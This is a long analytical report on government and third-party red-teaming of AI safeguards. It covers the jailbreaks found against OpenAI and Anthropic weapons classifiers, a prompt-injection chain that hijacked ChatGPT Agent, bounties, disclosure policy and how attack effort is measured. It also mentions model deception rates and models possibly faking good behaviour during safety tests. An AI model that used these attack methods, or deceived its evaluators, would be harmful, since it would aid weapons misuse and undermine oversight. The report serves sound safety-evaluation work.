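OpenAI also reported UK AISI's opinion that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags during its development. This is encouraging, but only OpenAI has published it. In its own short post, AISI welcomed the access it had received and gave no verdict on the safeguards. Neither organisation published how much effort an attack took at the start and at the end, which would have shown how much had changed. In July, the AI Lab Watch critic had raised the similar problem that outsiders could not tell how hard it would be to find new flaws once OpenAI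 had fixed the ones testers reported.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's collaboration centred on its Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates the classifiers' training examples from a set of written rules, the "constitution" in the name. CAISI and UK AISI tested several early versions, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released, and later tested newer ones.

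Like OpenAI, Anthropic supplied prototypes, helpful-only models and its detailed content rules, along with its graded configurations. It also shared a record of known vulnerabilities, which saved the testers from rediscovering them.

The main difference was that OpenAI let testers read why its monitor had reached a decision, whereas Anthropic showed them its classifiers' scores as they worked. A written explanation helps a person understand a mistake, but a score is more useful to software that tries many variations and keeps the most promising. The government teams built software that improved attacks step by step, and shortly before September it turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic said it was using the result to improve its safeguards, but did not say it had already fixed the weakness.

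Testers also misled the early classifiers with hidden instructions, a weakness Anthropic patched, and found several ways to disguise prohibited content. One universal jailbreak that relied on disguise led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, a much bigger job than a patch. Anthropic estimated in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) that it could often adjust a classifier within one to ten days, but that new defensive techniques or changes of architecture would take weeks to months. Testing a model for a week before launch can therefore leave time to adjust a classifier, but seldom to make these larger changes.

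Anthropic's post does not describe the new structure, but a redesign its researchers published four months later addresses a similar weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the older system used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer on its own. A disguised answer can look harmless without the question. The new classifier checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

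Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older system in 695,000 queries, and two in the new one in 226,000. At the older system's rate they would have found about four, so the drop to two could easily be luck. A later version did better in a longer test, with five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries compared with about eleven expected at the old rate. The first version of the new classifier also cost about 50 per cent more to run than the old pair of classifiers, and Anthropic had to do further work to reduce the cost. Such costs are one reason for a company to keep patching individual attacks for as long as it can.

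### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

In the biology tests, the attacker was the user, but CAISI studied agent hijacking, in which an outsider turns an agent against its user by planting instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. CAISI had prepared for this in earlier experiments with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated hijacking tests. According to NIST, its staff spent several days fixing and extending AgentDojo, then tried new attack methods they had developed with UK AISI.

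OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped the team understand how the product was built before attacking the released version. The team found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities of the traditional kind. At first it thought they were useless to an attacker because the product's other protections blocked them, but it got past those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with a hijacking attack. OpenAI put the success rate of the whole chain at about 50 per cent.

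Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. A success rate of one in two is enough for a criminal who can set the same trap for many people, since failed attempts have few consequences for the criminal and each success may give access to someone's email or bank account.

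A conventional security tester might have found the two vulnerabilities but given them a low priority, while a specialist in tricking language models might never have looked for them. CAISI's team included both kinds of expert and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. Several cybersecurity organisations had tested the product for hijacking before its release. OpenAI had also measured how often the model ignored planted instructions, but this covered only the model's behaviour and would not have revealed faults in the surrounding software.

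OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. A narrow software flaw is often much quicker to fix than a classifier that misclassifies a whole class of disguised text. OpenAI has also responded quickly without government involvement. In 2026 the security firm Zenity reported another flaw, and OpenAI accepted the finding within a day and fixed the flaw within days, according to SecurityWeek.

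### The red team's working day

In May 2026 reporters from The New York Times watched four members of UK AISI's red team try to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot, which the newspaper agreed not to name. The testers first asked it themselves in various ways. When the chatbot refused, they used their own software to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and eventually it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

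The article does not mention whether a biologist checked the recipe. Such a check matters because some jailbreaks make a model noticeably worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that disguised their content, and Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 with one and 32 with the other. UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5 did not have this effect, so testers have to measure it for each jailbreak.

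Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. The team had also recently got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours of work. This does not contradict OpenAI's 2025 account of strengthening its safeguards, which concerned biology, but a company that has improved its defences in one area may still have weak ones in another. The institute told the newspaper that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

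Much of the job is ordinary research and programming. In a September 2026 job advertisement, the AI Security Institute's Misuse Red Team describes research scientists who choose the questions and design experiments, and engineers who build the systems to run them at scale. Typical projects include writing software that attacks safeguards automatically, studying how attackers might corrupt a model's training data, and producing reports that developers can act on. In February 2026, the institute had published one automated technique, which it said could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Another advertised project tests how well monitoring can spot someone developing a jailbreak over many separate conversations.

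The team shares its findings with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, British officials and other governments, but the institute keeps much of its research private. Recruitment is difficult. Staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000, and many turned down far larger packages from AI companies.

### Help that an attacker would not have

Real attackers lack this access and face bans, so the time UK AISI needed to find a jailbreak is weak evidence of how long an outsider would need. But the help is useful for finding and fixing flaws, because testers have limited time before a launch, while attackers can continue for as long as the product exists. OpenAI said that inside access made the red-teaming more efficient, and its results for GPT-5 are consistent with that. Nineteen biologists without such access worked for about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged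 that only three of the reports contained information practically useful for making a weapon, and that the monitor would have blocked those three. FAR.AI spent 80 hours and found no attack that got past every layer and still produced good answers, but UK AISI, with its inside access, found one.

However, OpenAI did not publish how many hours the institute worked, so outsiders cannot calculate how many flaws it found per hour. The institute had also been studying OpenAI's defences since May. Some of its success probably came from practice and skill, and readers cannot separate these from the effect of access using the published results.

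There is some evidence for the argument about bans. During the ChatGPT Agent tests, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. Every active tester was queued for human review, and staff banned them all. In a public contest to jailbreak GPT-5, run by the security company Gray Swan, the system blocked participants about once every four messages. At that rate, anyone who needs hundreds of attempts to develop an attack would leave a long record of blocked messages. But the testers in the two-day test were paid to send prohibited requests and had little reason to hide. OpenAI did not report how quickly it banned them, or what would have happened if they had come back under other names.

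The AI Lab Watch critic expected offenders to use multiple accounts. OpenAI has measures against this, but it published no test of them. People who reach a model through another company's software are even harder to police. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that it may struggle to tell whether a software developer or one of their customers is looking for dangerous information. It introduced a way for developers to label their users, so that it could block one user without cutting off the rest.

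Bans also work best against people who need help for a long time. OpenAI and Anthropic both assume that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to return to the model over weeks or months. Anthropic conceded in its May report that a non-expert might get a useful plan in a short time and carry it out without the model. Someone using a jailbreak copied from another person could get such a plan before a reviewer opened the conversation. Companies should therefore fix the flaws that privileged testers find, even if few outsiders could have found them.

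### Bug bounties and the British disclosure proposal

Alongside the government testing, Anthropic ran a bug bounty that offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its weapons safeguards, offering more for methods that worked on more questions and gave better answers. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack classifiers that Anthropic had not yet deployed publicly.

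An earlier public challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000 for passing all eight levels, but only one did so with a fully universal jailbreak. Large contests produce duplicate findings. In the Gray Swan contest, participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality reports, which OpenAI summarized as six distinct methods.

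Participants in Anthropic's challenge were working towards a prize, and many moved on to the next question as soon as an answer passed. Their answers therefore probably understated what the jailbreaks could produce. A government team with months of access can refine an attack and then test the company's fix.

The best evidence that companies need expert testing as well as bounties comes from Cunningham and colleagues. In the bounty programme for one version of Anthropic's redesigned classifiers, nobody found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer every target question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have overestimated this version's strength.

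The government institutes also crowdsource some red-teaming. CAISI worked with Gray Swan on a competition to attack AI agents and discussed it in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. UK AISI helped judge a Gray Swan challenge and drew on that experience when considering how companies should handle reports from strangers.

The AI Security Institute wrote *From bugs to bypasses* with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and published it on 2 September 2025. It examines how far the software industry's methods for disclosing vulnerabilities would work for AI safeguards. Traditionally, someone who finds a software flaw tells the manufacturer privately, allows time for a repair and then makes the flaw public. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the two agencies drew up principles for both "safeguard bypass" bounty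 programmes and disclosure programmes.

They recommended that a developer define success clearly, look for weaknesses itself and address them before inviting anyone else, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* adds that the agencies expected such programmes to encourage responsible disclosure and keep safeguards effective after release. They warned that sorting through the reports could be expensive, and that a developer without mature security practices might mishandle them. They also noted that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

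The comparison with software is imperfect, and the agencies left several of the hardest questions open. A software bug often affects only one product, but the same jailbreak may work on models from several companies, and it was unclear who should coordinate the response. A jailbreak's severity is also hard to judge without knowing where the model is used. The same jailbreak might be trivial in a homework helper but serious in an agent with access to laboratory equipment.

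Nearly a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies' bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks were open only to accepted participants who signed confidentiality agreements, and the companies graded the reports themselves using unpublished criteria. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

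Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because they need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. Anthropic's experience gives some support to both sides. It patched some of the government's findings quickly but had to rebuild its safeguards because of another. But even when a repair will take months, the developer can't start it until it hears about the problem.

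Anthropic has since opened a less restrictive, unpaid channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar channels for other dangers, and eventually an independent clearing house to grade reports, alert every affected company and set a time limit for secrecy. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. He says companies dispute the severity of even his organisation's findings and decide for themselves when to fix the problems.

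Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated software fixes between researchers and manufacturers since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process, though AI companies can still choose whether to respond.

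## 2025: what the result of an open-ended search shows, and how it is measured

A team that gets past a model's safeguards has proved that the safeguards can fail, but not how many other ways past them exist or how hard it would be for an outsider to find one. A team that searches and finds no way past them has shown even less.

Two results that Anthropic published in February 2025 show how easily a search that finds no universal jailbreak can be followed by one that does. In a bounty programme for a prototype of its classifiers, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a single method that would get ten prohibited questions answered, and nobody found one. The company then opened an updated version, which refused fewer harmless requests, to the public for a week. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on this challenge. Nobody passed all eight levels in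 the first five days, but one team eventually did so with a universal jailbreak. Because the two versions differed, the second result does not prove that the prototype had a similar weakness. But it gives reason to doubt that such systems were out of reach of ordinary jailbreakers, as the first result might have suggested.

Results like these can inform a decision only after someone has defined what the safeguards are for and how much resistance is enough. UK AISI worked on the first question in February 2025 and the second in May.

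### Five steps for judging safeguards

The AI Security Institute published *Principles for safeguard evaluation* on 4 February, with a template of questions for developers to answer. The institute recommended that a developer begin by stating what its safeguards must achieve. For example, if a usage policy forbids customers to use the model for cyberattacks, the requirement is that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

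Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep attackers from getting access to it, and maintenance measures keep both kinds working over time. The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards are good enough, using red-teaming of the whole system or of single layers, fixed sets of requests, and automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of this evidence or check it. The fourth step is to plan how to repeat the assessment after release, because people will keep inventing jailbreaks. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan justify its claim, ideally after showing its reasoning to outside critics. It then publishes a version of that reasoning with sensitive details removed.

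Much of the value lies in the first step, writing the requirement. Without a written requirement, a tester and a company can disagree about whether an answer is a failure, as happened with some of the submissions on ChatGPT Agent. But the developer both writes the requirement and decides at the end whether it has been met. The institute did not specify how much effort safeguards should withstand, so a company could set a low requirement, follow all five steps, and still release a model that an expert can jailbreak in ten minutes.

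### Turning effort into risk

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published on 29 May, addressed the missing question of which measure of safeguards to use and what value of it corresponds to a given level of risk. It introduced *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a worked example by researchers from the institute, Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies AI safety) and elsewhere. The example concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. The developer cannot argue that the model knows too little, so its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough in a particular use) has to rest on the safeguards.

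The developer wants to show that the assistant adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm, measured in a unit such as deaths per year. It considers only novice attackers, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

To measure the safeguards, specialists first write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Each red-team member then tries to get them answered, in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the unprotected model would have been. This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the tester had got answered after each hour of work. Banning testers' accounts would waste their time, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds hours to their total. It gets the number of hours from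 a second team, which tries to open new accounts despite identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours that anyone worked.

Clymer and colleagues convert the curves into risk with a simple model. The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker puts in time t, and f(t) describes how attackers differ in the time they are willing to put in. The developer works out R for a world without the assistant, for the assistant without safeguards, and for the assistant with them. The uplift is the last of these minus the first.

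In this calculation, safeguards only add a delay. If an attacker with the unprotected model makes Q requests a week, r requests take r/Q weeks. With safeguards, the attacker needs a further E(r) weeks to get the same r answers, where E(r) comes from the red team's curves. The attacker therefore reaches the same chance of success after r/Q + E(r) weeks instead of r/Q.

As an invented example of the delay's effect, suppose that 100 people a year begin an attempt. With an unprotected assistant, someone who asks ten questions a week has a 10 per cent chance of success after eight weeks, no chance before then, and no better chance later. Forty people would persist for eight weeks, so about four succeed. Suppose also that the red team's curves imply that getting those 80 answers past the safeguards takes another six weeks. Only ten people would persist for 14 weeks, so about one succeeds. If one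 attempt every two years would have succeeded without any assistant, the safeguards have cut the assistant's contribution from 3.5 successes a year to 0.5.

### The links in the argument

The developer first has to claim that the model could significantly help only novices following one known route. The evidence for this claim is experts' interpretation of the capability tests. The claim excludes well-funded groups with trained staff, which gets harder to defend as models become useful to experts too.

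It then has to show that the requests in the test resemble those a real attacker would make. This may be possible for a harm with one well-understood route. Where there are many routes, Clymer and colleagues suggest including tasks that are especially easy or close to innocent work. They reason that testers who cannot get help with those tasks would probably fail with the rest.

The tested safeguards must also be no stronger than the ones customers encounter. The hypothetical developer patches every jailbreak it learns of within 24 hours. During the test it also patches after every three answered requests, because experts judge that a novice could not use more than three answers in a day. Without these extra patches, a tester with one good jailbreak would get through the whole list of requests before the daily patch, which a real attacker could not do. However, daily patching is faster than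 the repair times that Anthropic estimated for its own classifiers that month. A jailbreak also stays open if it triggers no classifier and its discoverer tells nobody, because the developer does not know it needs patching.

There is more support for the claim that the red team is better than the novices. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a wage plus a bonus for success, drops the weakest performers and employs nobody with shares in the company. Testers can use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets, and they learn the score of each answer, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. But the claim compares individuals, and one talented stranger who posts a jailbreak online makes every novice who reads it as capable as the stranger. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the search to continue for months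 after release, and want the developer to buy jailbreaks itself when they are cheap enough for a novice.

The developer also assumes that the model will behave in use as it does in the test. The argument in May 2025 was partly that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That judgement applied to the models of the time, and a developer would have to make it again for each new model.

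The least reliable step is converting hours into risk. A developer can improve its estimate of the delay by hiring more testers, but red-teaming cannot measure how many people begin an attempt each year or how many weeks they would persist. Risk is proportional to the number of attempts, so a tenfold error in that number produces a tenfold error in the result. The only evidence offered for the risk model's inputs and assumptions is expert assessment. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and concede that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. One is that attempts are independent of each other, which is false once attackers share a jailbreak. Another is that an attacker facing safeguards asks the same questions in the same order as one facing none, when a sensible attacker would begin with whatever the safeguards let through. They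 call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that it is still generally better than no model. That seems right for comparing two sets of safeguards, where many of the errors cancel out, but the model is much less convincing as support for a claim that risk is below a fixed threshold. Making every assumption cautious does not solve this, because a developer that always assumes the worst will raise false alarms and restrict a useful product unnecessarily.

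The argument also relies on the developer's promise to correct any dangerous deployment within a month, by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access. To test whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made every safeguard useless. Risk crossed the threshold three months later, because the simulated novices still had weeks of work to do. The three months depend on the example settings, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month promise arbitrary. The argument fails for harms that need only a few requests and a few days, and they left such cases to future work. Some cyberattacks may be of this kind, and UK testers developed a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in just six hours in 2026, according to The Decoder.

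Finally, the safeguards have to stay in place. The evidence for this is that the developer has committed to keeping them and that an outsider is unlikely to be able to remove them. But a developer under commercial pressure could weaken them itself, and an outside reader of the safety case would have no way to tell.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI measured red-team effort by the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years and had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The published times allow four comparisons, and the ratios in the last column are calculated from those times.

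| Comparison | Quicker to jailbreak | Slower to jailbreak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems with releases six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

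In the PDF edition, UK AISI labelled the last three comparisons "+10x across providers", although only one of them compares providers and the ratios differ.

The first comparison became the headline result. The expert broke the earlier system by finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, but had to develop a new and complex attack for the later one, which took 40 times as long. This difference matters to an attacker, but it may not last. If somebody published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next person might need only ten minutes until the developer repaired the fault. The attacks succeeded on 98 per cent of requests for the earlier system and 89 per cent for the later one, so an equally effective attack on the later system might have taken even longer.

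UK AISI expected a novice to need far longer than its experts. It also warned that compliance with harmful requests may be a poor guide to risk, because a compliant answer can be wrong or too hard for a novice to understand. The 98 and 89 per cent figures are therefore limited evidence of risk, although the institute reports elsewhere in the same document that its jailbreaks extract information nearly as accurate as that from an unprotected model.

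In the safety case, an attacker who finds a lasting universal jailbreak does that work once and then gets later answers with almost no extra effort. An attempt there takes more than two weeks, or at least 80 hours of full-time work. Seven hours spent finding a jailbreak would lengthen it by less than a tenth, and few people determined enough to start would give up over that. Safeguards of this strength can still deter novices if novices take many times longer than experts, or if bans and repairs repeatedly force them to start again. The published timings don't cover either point.

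The institute did not name the models or companies. It also left out how many people worked on each system, how many requests they tried, what inside access they had, and how much the times varied between experts. Its stated aim was to show broad trends instead of ranking developers, and companies may share prototypes more freely with a tester that does not embarrass them. But a hospital or bank choosing between the two providers in the second comparison cannot tell which one took 30 minutes. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test or judge whether the two systems in the headline were typical or the most striking pair.

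UK AISI's 40-fold figure came from comparing two systems. The institute did not say that they came from the same company or that one replaced the other, and it stressed that progress was much slower for some companies, for requests outside biology and for open-weight models. But the British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described a rise "between model generations" and "a roughly 40-fold improvement". Computer Weekly then wrote of "multiple model generations".

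Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer cannot repair copies it does not control. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute used outside data to estimate that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 it found that two recent open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If an ability becomes available without effective safeguards after about half a year, good safeguards on closed models delay unrestricted access to it by roughly that long. The institute accepts this and argues that the delay is worth having because governments and companies can use it to prepare.

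The differences between kinds of request are easier to explain. Companies build special monitors for biology and leave other subjects to the model's own training. A strict filter would also block fewer innocent uses in biology than in other subjects. Even within a prohibited subject, the testers found some requests that models answered without any jailbreak. In the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) pointed out that these differences produce seemingly contradictory news about the same product. A system card can make a model look very robust while people on social media post offensive output from it within days, and both can be accurate.

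UK AISI also examined whether more capable models resist attack better. It took attacks from a public competition against AI agents that it had run with Gray Swan, and compared their success rate against each model with the model's score on a set of hard science questions. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies noted that the trend was slightly positive, but it was tiny compared with a 40-fold change. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much a company invests in them. Its testers are well placed to judge this, but they published no figures on investment, so the data show only that capability by itself explains little. The weak correlation also may not apply to the time needed for one universal jailbreak in biology, because the competition measured the average success of many attacks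 on agents.

The government said in December 2025 that the Trends Report was becoming a regular publication. By 26 October 2026 the institute had not announced a second one on its blog, so the public has no later timings on the same measure.

### How much one search can tell

Davies called the time needed for an attack "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that a team finds jailbreaks at a constant rate, so its chance of finding one in the next hour is the same however long it has been searching. If the true average time to a first success is m hours, the chance of finding none in t hours is e^(−t/m).

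Suppose the team succeeds after 7 hours. If the true average time to success were 1.9 hours, a search would take 7 hours or longer only 2.5 per cent of the time. If the average were 277 hours, a search would succeed within 7 hours only 2.5 per cent of the time. So this one search gives a 95 per cent interval for the average that runs from about 1.9 hours to 277 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work for one person.

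Suppose that another team searches for 40 hours and finds nothing. If the average were about 13 hours, this would happen 5 per cent of the time, so the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the average is above about 13 hours. As a rule of thumb, a search that finds nothing rules out, at this confidence level, averages shorter than a third of its length. A company that reports a clean 40-hour test has therefore not shown that the next team would also find nothing in 40 hours. An average of 50 hours, for example, would be consistent with both teams' results.

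Comparisons between models are even less precise, because both times are uncertain. On the same assumption, with a single timing for each model, times of ten minutes and seven hours are consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. For 30 minutes and five hours, the range is about 0.25 to 390, so luck alone could explain the tenfold gap between providers. UK AISI's testers know much more about the systems than the published times show, and they may be right that one is far stronger, but those times are not enough to establish it.

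The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's results. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours on the prototype, which implies an average of more than about 1,000 hours per jailbreak. They found one in 3,700 hours on the public version, which is consistent with an average anywhere from about 660 hours to well over 100,000. The two versions could therefore have been equally hard to break, despite the different outcomes.

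### Why the rate is not constant

Engineers have long used this arithmetic for equipment that breaks down during testing. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say the standard calculation assumes a single exponential distribution, which implies the constant rate assumed above. That assumption may be reasonable for a pump, but a red team differs from a pump in several ways.

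Because people differ greatly in skill, an hour from the best of the 183 participants in Anthropic's bounty probably achieved as much as many hours from the least experienced. An average based on their combined 3,000 hours describes only that group, and a specialist may easily beat it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers of its later classifiers spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The rule of thumb would put the average above about 570 hours, but only for testers like those.

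Access also affects the rate, since a tester who can read a monitor's reasoning may need far fewer attempts than one who sees only refusals.

Testers also learn as they work. In Anthropic's public challenge, all four people who passed every level did so in the last two of seven days. If participants had worked equally hard each day and discovered jailbreaks at a constant rate, the chance of all four finishing in those two days would be less than 1%. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have increased effort later, but accumulated knowledge is the likelier main cause. Testers also carry what they learn from one model to the next. UK AISI's experts had six more months of practice when they tested the second system in the 40-fold comparison, so the comparison may understate how much its safeguards improved. A team can also run out of good ideas, after which additional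 hours of testing yield less.

The company keeps changing the system during the search. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, runs a public tracker of how models respond to biological requests. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores change from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers are adjusting their safeguards. A forty-hour search spread over a month may therefore test several different systems.

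Automation makes hours a doubtful measure of testing effort. If an expert spends four hours writing a program and leaves it running for a week, the effort could count as four hours or as 172. By February 2026, the AI Security Institute's automated technique was generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. There is no fixed rate for converting chip-hours to expert hours, so a table that lists only expert time leaves out much of the work.

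These effects push in different directions, so no single correction factor will turn a government team's seven hours into an outsider's time.

### Other ways to report effort

Testers time how long it takes to develop a universal jailbreak, but they define one differently, so a method that one group counts might fall just short of another group's standard. Cunningham and colleagues used eight target questions and counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. They relied on red-teamers to report their own development time. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, while UK AISI asks for accuracy close to that of an unprotected model.

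GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, wants developers to report in a standard form how easily testers can get past their safeguards and how well the model performs once they have. Developers would report separately for each major way they offer a model, since its protections may differ between platforms.

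One improvement would be to publish a curve instead of a single time. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a method from medical statistics, where researchers track the share of patients still alive after each year, to track the share of harmful goals still unachieved after each attack strategy. One minus that share gives a discovery curve, and the area under it summarises how early the successes came. Suppose testers get each of two models to help with eight out of ten harmful goals within 20 strategies. If most successes came on the second strategy against model A and on the eighteenth against model B, the final scores are equal but model B is clearly harder to attack. The method also includes goals that nobody achieved, which an average of successful times would leave out. Counting strategies avoids comparing people's hours with computers', though it treats a trivial strategy and an elaborate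 one as equal.

FAR.AI measures effort by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. It calculated that an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend $58 to find a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 across all the areas tested, or $24 for cyber alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

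Two searches found nothing, and reporting them as a lower limit on cost is more informative than announcing that the models passed. FAR.AI says the result does not certify the models as safe. Naming the models lets customers act on the figures and lets companies dispute them. But the figures describe a low-skilled attacker using one set of tools, and FAR.AI held back some of the attacks in that set. It found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

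## Late 2025: pay, confidentiality and publication in testers' contracts

A contracted tester can publish its findings only as far as its contract allows, and for years outsiders knew little about those contracts. METR, the nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and that nobody should call the work an audit. On 19 November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its own agreements in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, which made such terms easier to judge.

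### Three forms of outside assessment

OpenAI divides outside assessments into three kinds. In an independent evaluation, an outside team does open-ended work and reaches its own conclusion about an ability such as hacking. In a methodology review, outsiders examine experiments that OpenAI has run. In subject-matter expert probing, specialists record in a survey how much a model helped with their own tasks.

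OpenAI keeps red teaming separate from all of these and uses the term more narrowly than most people do, to mean stress-testing particular safeguards and collecting data for later evaluations. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes red-team campaigns in which more than 400 outside testers worked for over 5,000 hours. In one, 25 people from defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to plan violent attacks with GPT-5 and the older o3 side by side, without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-5's answer safer 65 per cent of the time. The categories overlap in practice, since SecureBio also red-teamed GPT-5 by hand as part of its independent evaluation. However, the printed clauses come from agreements on pre-deployment assessments, so people hired for a red-team campaign may work under different terms.

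Four organisations carried out independent evaluations of GPT-5, each with somewhat different access.

| Tester | Subject | Access or limits | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Acting without human help | Three weeks; model's reasoning visible in some tests | Completes tasks of about 2 h 15 min half the time (o3: 1 h 30 min) |
| Apollo Research | Deception | Rate-limited access to the model's reasoning | Deceptive in about 4% of runs (o3: 8%) |
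| SecureBio | Biology | Versions with and without refusals | About level with o3 |
| Irregular, then called Pattern Labs | Hacking | 50 turns per challenge | Solved 25 of 36 challenges, but none of the four hardest |

METR's figure refers to the time a person would need for the same task. Its 95 per cent range for GPT-5 ran from 65 minutes to four and a half hours, so the improvement over o3 is uncertain. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to sabotage AI development or to copy itself and operate beyond human control. This conclusion relied partly on OpenAI's assurances about its own training, for instance that it had not directly pressured the model to hide its reasoning. METR said this information made it much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-deployment tests.

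SecureBio's results include a helpful-only version of GPT-5 labelled 26 July, 12 days before the launch. On SecureBio's questions about human pathogens, this version scored 43 per cent and the ordinary version scored 54 per cent. A helpful-only model can therefore be weaker than the product customers get, and testers who rely on it alone may underestimate the product's capabilities.

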